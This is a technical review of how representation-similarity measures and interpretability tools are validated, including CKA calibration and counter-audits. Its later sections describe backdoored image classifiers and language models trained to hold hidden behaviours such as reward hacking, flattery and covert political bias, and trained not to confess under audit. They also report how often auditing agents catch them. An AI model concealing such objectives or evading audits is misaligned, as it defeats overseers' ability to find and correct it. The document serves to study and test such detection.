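A setting can also change what a measure is. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proposed GULP in 2022 to capture how differently two representations would serve as inputs to ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. That sounds like a measure designed for the 2021 test. Yet for BERT on SST-2, GULP correlates with accuracy gaps at −0.36 and with output divergence at −0.30. Klabunde and colleagues had set the penalty to zero. With no penalty and two layers of *p* neurons each, the squared GULP distance reduces to

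$$2p - 2\sum_i \rho_i^2$$

where the ρᵢ are the correlations from CCA. In this form GULP ignores the size of every direction, just as mean CCA does. The poor scores therefore say little about GULP with a positive penalty, which would give small directions less weight.

### How much similarity chance produces

Unrelated data can have a CKA similarity above 0.9. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two independent sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, and measured a CKA similarity of 0.976 between them. The paper is about model fingerprinting, which means working out whether one language model derives from another. REEF, an existing fingerprinting method, compares models by CKA on 200 inputs.

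The formula for linear CKA accounts for the figure. Suppose each layer has *d* neurons with independent random activations of variance 1 on *n* inputs. The inner product of two unrelated neurons then has an expected square of *n*. The top of the fraction sums *d*² of these squares, which gives about *nd*². The bottom has roughly the same sum plus *d* products of a neuron with itself, each with a square of about *n*². The similarity is therefore close to

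$$\frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

and 8,192/8,392 is 0.976. For a layer as wide as BERT base, with 768 neurons, one would need about 14,600 inputs to bring this chance level down to 0.05. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance level is usually lower.

For CKA there is a direct correction. Debiased CKA leaves out the comparison of each input with itself and adjusts the remaining terms, and it reduces the 0.976 to 0.001. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a method that works for any measure:

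1. Compute the similarity *s* of the two representations.
2. Shuffle the inputs in one of them, so that each input's activations are paired with those of a random other input, and recompute the similarity. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
3. Pool the real value with the shuffled ones and take as a threshold τ the value that about 95% of the pool does not exceed.
4. Report the calibrated score, which is zero at or below the threshold and still 1 for a perfect match:

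$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw similarity of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

The method also corrects for searching over layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deep networks because having more pairs of layers makes a high score by chance more likely. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the best match each time, and set the threshold from those maxima. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

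They used this calibration to re-examine Huh and colleagues' 2024 claim that vision and language models come to represent the world alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images, calibration cut the correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. Measures based on nearest neighbours kept a correlation near 0.85. Their chance level depends on the number of neighbours counted and does not grow with network width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, it is about 1%.

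Calibration shows whether two representations are more alike than unrelated data would be. It doesn't show whether differences in a measure go with differences in what networks can do, which is what the 2021 test checks. Networks that differ only in their random seed will usually score far above chance, but a measure can still rank them in an order unrelated to their behaviour.

Tang and colleagues applied debiased CKA to seven larger language models from different families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and no common ancestor. The similarities ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, compared with an average of 0.46 when they reset the same models to random weights. Training had made the models' representations more similar, so high similarity was a poor guide to ancestry. With REEF's settings, one Qwen3 model was closer to an unrelated Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than to its instruction-tuned version (0.674),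 even after debiasing.

Calibration would probably change few of the 2021 scores, because they depend only on the order of the distances. If every pair has the same threshold, calibration preserves the order of all pairs above that threshold. The HANS comparisons use layers of equal width and the same sentences, so their thresholds should be close. The scores most likely to change are those for layer depth in the image networks, where layers of different sizes are pooled and some have more neurons than there are inputs. Component deletion is also worth checking, because removing directions changes the chance level.

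### Progress on the challenge set

Ding and colleagues offered their fourth benchmark as a target for better measures. Khandait and Gerken tried it with AD-CKA, which compares whole networks instead of single layers. For each layer they take CKA's table of similarities between the *n* inputs, centre it to get *S*, and turn it into a matrix of probabilities:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha S$$

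The first term adds 1/*n* to every entry, and α is small enough that no entry is negative. Each row adds up to 1, so *P* describes a random walk that steps more often between inputs with similar activations. Multiplying the matrices of several layers gives a walk that takes one step in each layer. AD-CKA is the CKA similarity between two networks' matrix products. With a single layer it reduces to ordinary CKA, because centring removes the constant term and scaling by α doesn't change CKA.

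AD-CKA reaches a Spearman's rho of 0.41 on Antonymy and 0.20 on Numerical, compared with 0.243 and 0.122 for the best 2021 averages. Khandait and Gerken print these values under Kendall's tau, but they appear to have swapped the column labels, because the baselines in that column match the rho values that Ding and colleagues report, and the baselines in the other column match the tau values.

The comparison somewhat favours AD-CKA, because each 2021 figure is an average over eight layers, including some that carry almost no signal. On Numerical, CKA scored 0.260 at layer 6 and 0.250 at layer 7, so ordinary CKA on a well-chosen layer beats AD-CKA, though nobody would have known in advance to choose layer 6. On Antonymy, AD-CKA beats the 2021 measures at every layer. The best of them, PWCCA at layer 6, scored 0.346, about 0.06 lower than AD-CKA. That gap is small for a sample of a hundred models,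 especially since they share only ten pretraining runs. Khandait and Gerken give no confidence intervals.

They used all eight layers on this benchmark, so they could not pick the layers that worked. They had more freedom on ReSi, where they used different layers for different tests and architectures. For BERT's accuracy gaps, they chose five layers spread through the network. These gave 0.43 on SST-2, higher than any of the 24 original measures, but −0.09 on MNLI.

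AD-CKA improves on the 2021 averages, but its correlation on the Numerical test is still only 0.20. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the random walk. A simple control would average the ordinary CKA distances over all eight layers for each pair of networks, then compute one correlation. If that correlation were about 0.4 on Antonymy, using every layer would be enough to explain the result. The method may also be hard to extend to deep networks, because the product of many transition matrices approaches a uniform matrix. Khandait and Gerken limit it to eight layers for this reason.

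### Running the test today

1. Choose the behaviour first, and check that the networks differ in it by more than the noise in the test set.
2. Score each measure against disagreement between outputs as well as accuracy gaps. If the two give different rankings, report both.
3. Include Procrustes distance, CKA and a nearest-neighbour measure such as Jaccard similarity. All three are cheap to try, and each has done well somewhere.
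4. Fix the scaling, the layers and any pooling over words or image positions before looking at scores. Publish the results for every layer.
5. Use many more inputs than neurons where possible. Otherwise use debiased CKA or calibrate by shuffling, especially if the layers differ in width.
6. Estimate uncertainty by resampling whole training runs, and keep networks that share a pretraining run together.
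7. Repeat the test on a second dataset and a second architecture before recommending a measure for general use.

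## Using the same test on other interpretability tools

Other interpretability tools produce pictures of what a network responds to, or describe its activations in words. Researchers often offer these tools as audits, meaning ways to find flaws that a model's ordinary test results don't reveal. Ding and colleagues point out that it is often unclear what such an audit reliably picks up. They describe their own work as a counter-audit, in which researchers collect models with known differences in behaviour and check whether a tool's output reflects those differences. They suggest also testing tools on models with backdoors, which misclassify any input that contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. A tool that explains such a model's predictions ought to reveal the backdoor.

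Parts of the idea predate the 2021 paper. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. Many visualisation methods failed such basic tests of validity. Ding and colleagues cite *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* by Leavitt and Morcos (2020) when they warn about intuition and researchers' freedom to choose criteria.

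The recipe for a counter-audit has four steps:

1. Train several normal models that differ only in their random seed.
2. Train altered models, each with a known difference in behaviour.
3. Run the tool on every model with the same inputs, and choose a distance between its outputs.
4. Count an altered model as detected if its output is further from the normal models' outputs than they are from each other.

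Here, sensitivity is the share of altered models that the tool detects, and specificity is the share of normal models that it doesn't flag. The threshold for flagging a model is set by the variation between seeds, as in the component-deletion test. The tool can return any kind of output, as long as one can measure the distance between two outputs.

### Visualisations of image classifiers

Denain and Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, carried out this plan in *Auditing Visualizations* (2022). They tested five visualisation methods on 50 random test images, using 12 normal and 24 altered copies of ResNet-50 (a larger relative of the earlier ResNet-14) trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories of pictures.

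Four of the methods mark the parts of an image that matter to the prediction. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back to individual pixels and keeps only positive influences. Integrated Gradients adds up each pixel's influence as the image changes gradually from a baseline to the original. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer to highlight large regions, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. The fifth method, Caricatures, generates a new image that exaggerates what a chosen layer responds to in the original. Denain and Steinhardt averaged its scores over seven layers.

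For an image *x*, let *z* be the visualisation from the model under test and *z*₁, …, *zₙ* those from the *n* = 12 normal models. The anomaly score is

$$A(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i,z_j)}$$

The numerator is the average distance from the tested model to the normal models, and the denominator is the average distance between normal models. The distance *d* is LPIPS, which compares two pictures using another network's features and matches human judgements of similarity well. A method detects a model if the model's score, averaged over the 50 images, is higher than that of every normal model.

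| Alteration | Models | Guided Backprop. | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM (each) | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training on images altered to fool the network | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Training on restyled images, to favour shape over texture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue (class number printed on some training images) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
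| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods nearly always detected the models in the first three rows, but most of these had large alterations that lower accuracy on ordinary images, so measuring accuracy would have exposed them anyway. Results for backdoors and spurious cues depend heavily on the method. Caricatures detected all the backdoored models and 25% of those with spurious cues, while Integrated Gradients detected 17% and 100%. Using both methods would have caught 20 of the 24 models, and no method caught the other four.

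The choice of images probably explains some of the misses. A random sample of 50 images has only about a 5% chance of including one from a given missing class, so a method could usually succeed only if losing that class changed how the network processed images from other classes.

### Finding the affected inputs

A second test used images on which an altered model was known to behave oddly. For each of the 14 models in the last four rows of the table, Denain and Steinhardt took 40 affected images, such as ones with the backdoor trigger, and 40 ordinary ones. They computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a random affected image has a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 50%.

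Of the 154 AUROC scores, 54% lay between 40% and 60%, which Denain and Steinhardt treat as indistinguishable from chance. (The standard formula for two groups of 40 gives a slightly wider range, about 37% to 63%.) The 54% figure includes each of the seven Caricature layers separately, which makes the tools as a group look worse than most of them were. Of the 98 Caricature scores, 67 were near chance, compared with 15 of 56 for the other four methods.

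Integrated Gradients scored at least 94% on every backdoor, even though it had detected only one of the six backdoored models. The detection test used clean images, but the method's maps changed noticeably only on images with the trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have had no such images to try. For blurred faces, the four attribution methods scored 76% to 87% on pictures of people with harmonicas, the class that blurring harmed most, so they may have missed the blurring earlier because of the images sampled. But for missing classes, only two of the 33 scores exceeded 70%, even on pictures from the missing class.

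### A possible flaw in the detection rule

The anomaly score may make detection too easy. When the tested model is one of the 12 normal models, the numerator includes its distance to itself, which is zero. Denain and Steinhardt do not mention leaving this distance out. If they kept it, the normal models' scores average exactly 11/12, or about 0.92, on every image, while a new normal model would average about 1 and could be "detected" only because it is not one of the 12.

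The results limit how serious this problem can be. No method flagged any of the missing-class or blurred-face models, which were also outside the set, so being new was not enough to trigger detection. The extra zero could still have caused some borderline models to be flagged, most plausibly among those with backdoors or spurious cues. Removing the zero would raise the threshold, so the models that were missed would still be missed.

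Anyone can check whether the zero was kept, because the data released with *Auditing Visualizations* include the anomaly scores for every method, image and model. The 12 normal models' scores on a single image will average 0.92 if it was kept and 1 if it was left out.

A fairer rule would be to pool the tested model with the 12 normal ones, compute each model's average distance to the other 12, and flag the tested model if its average is the largest. This would flag a thirteenth normal model by chance about one time in 13, so the false-alarm rate is known to be about 8%. Lowering that rate requires more normal models.

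### Planted behaviours in language models

Researchers now run counter-audits on language models, usually by training a model to show a behaviour and asking an investigator to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its training was scored, and three of four human teams found it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead of human teams in *AuditBench* so that they could repeat the exercise many times.

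They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on documents that described it or on chat transcripts that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method that imitated evasive answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions, which gave 56 models. The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one extra tool in most configurations. It ran 16 times per model and configuration, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the behaviour.

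With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second language model to write varied openings of text, which the target model continues outside the usual chat format, and it needs no access to the target model's internals. Tools that read or change activations did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger concealment, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below chat alone.

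Even the gain on the easy models needs some caution, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including six of the 14 easy ones, and their averages appear to include the models used for tuning. One of those six is their main example of success with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can label. With this tool, the agent found the model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16 without it.

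The benchmark also measures sensitivity much better than specificity. Every target has a planted behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth is right. False alarms matter in practice. One tool, which steers the model's activations towards honesty, often made models admit to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. The agent followed these false leads, which lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Including some normal models, and scoring how often the agent reports a planted behaviour in them, would test specificity as the 2021 paper did.

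### Planted and natural flaws

The main objection to counter-audits is that planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, show that how a flaw is planted strongly affects how easy it is to find. They used seven training methods to build 61 small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often.

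The tools' success still varied widely. Using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the auditor identified the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed the quirk into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, the figure fell to 10.8%. It was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk only by imitating another altered model's outputs. The ranking of the training methods by success rate also varied across quirks and between the two base models. In all these tests, the auditor could compare the altered model with the original, which makes the task easier.

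In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations instead of planting it. The agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

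A second agent had to predict from the transcript whether each edit would change the behaviour, with or without a tool that reads activations. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit shifted how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it shifted it by at most 15. None of the three tools improved the agent's answers, although all three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour is easy to spot because it often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt.

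This is good evidence that success on planted flaws doesn't automatically carry over, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planting, because the task also changed from finding a hidden behaviour to predicting what causes a visible one. A cleaner comparison would include predicting the causes of planted behaviours.

The usual reply to the objection is that a tool that misses a known flaw gives no assurance about unknown ones. This reply is right when the planted flaw is easy to find. Denain and Steinhardt made their tests easy for this reason. Their normal models were nearly identical, and half of their backdoors affected 30% to 50% of the training images. They conclude that failing the tests is strong evidence against a tool, but passing them proves little. The reply is weaker for models trained to resist an audit, because a tool could miss the flaws in those models and still find ordinary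 ones.

Researchers can reduce the problem by checking the altered models before using them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes three criteria: the model reliably shows the behaviour, it keeps its general abilities, and neither its text nor its activations look obviously unnatural on unrelated prompts. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using several training methods and matching how often the models show the behaviour. Neither step makes a planted flaw natural, but a tool that succeeds on flaws planted in many ways is more likely to work on natural ones than a tool tested on flaws planted in only one way.

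### Designing a counter-audit

Every comparison should include old, simple baselines. Procrustes distance was one in 2021, and for language models the equivalent is plain conversation or the transcript alone. A baseline also helps answer the objection that an elaborate tool failed because the flaw was too hard to find, since a simple method may find the same flaw. For the bias against AI regulation, a method that only supplied the opening words of the model's replies succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, almost twice as many as the sparse autoencoder.

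The altered models should differ in several kinds of behaviour, because the ranking of methods can depend on which kind is tested. Among the visualisation methods, Caricatures ranked first and Integrated Gradients last on backdoors, but on spurious cues Integrated Gradients ranked first and Caricatures joint last.

Testers should also fix the distance, the inputs and the detection rule before they see any results. Guided Backpropagation detected four of the six backdoored models with the LPIPS distance computed from a network called AlexNet, but one and five with two other networks. Denain and Steinhardt reported all three versions, but someone who chose the network after seeing the results could have called the method nearly useless or nearly reliable. Testers should exclude any models used to tune a tool from its final score.

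Cases where every tool fails are worth publishing along with the models, as Ding and colleagues did with their challenge set. The four ResNets that no visualisation method detected are available for testing new tools. The 14 AuditBench models that combine transcript training with the stronger concealment are also available, and no tool beat plain chat on them by more than 2.1 percentage points.
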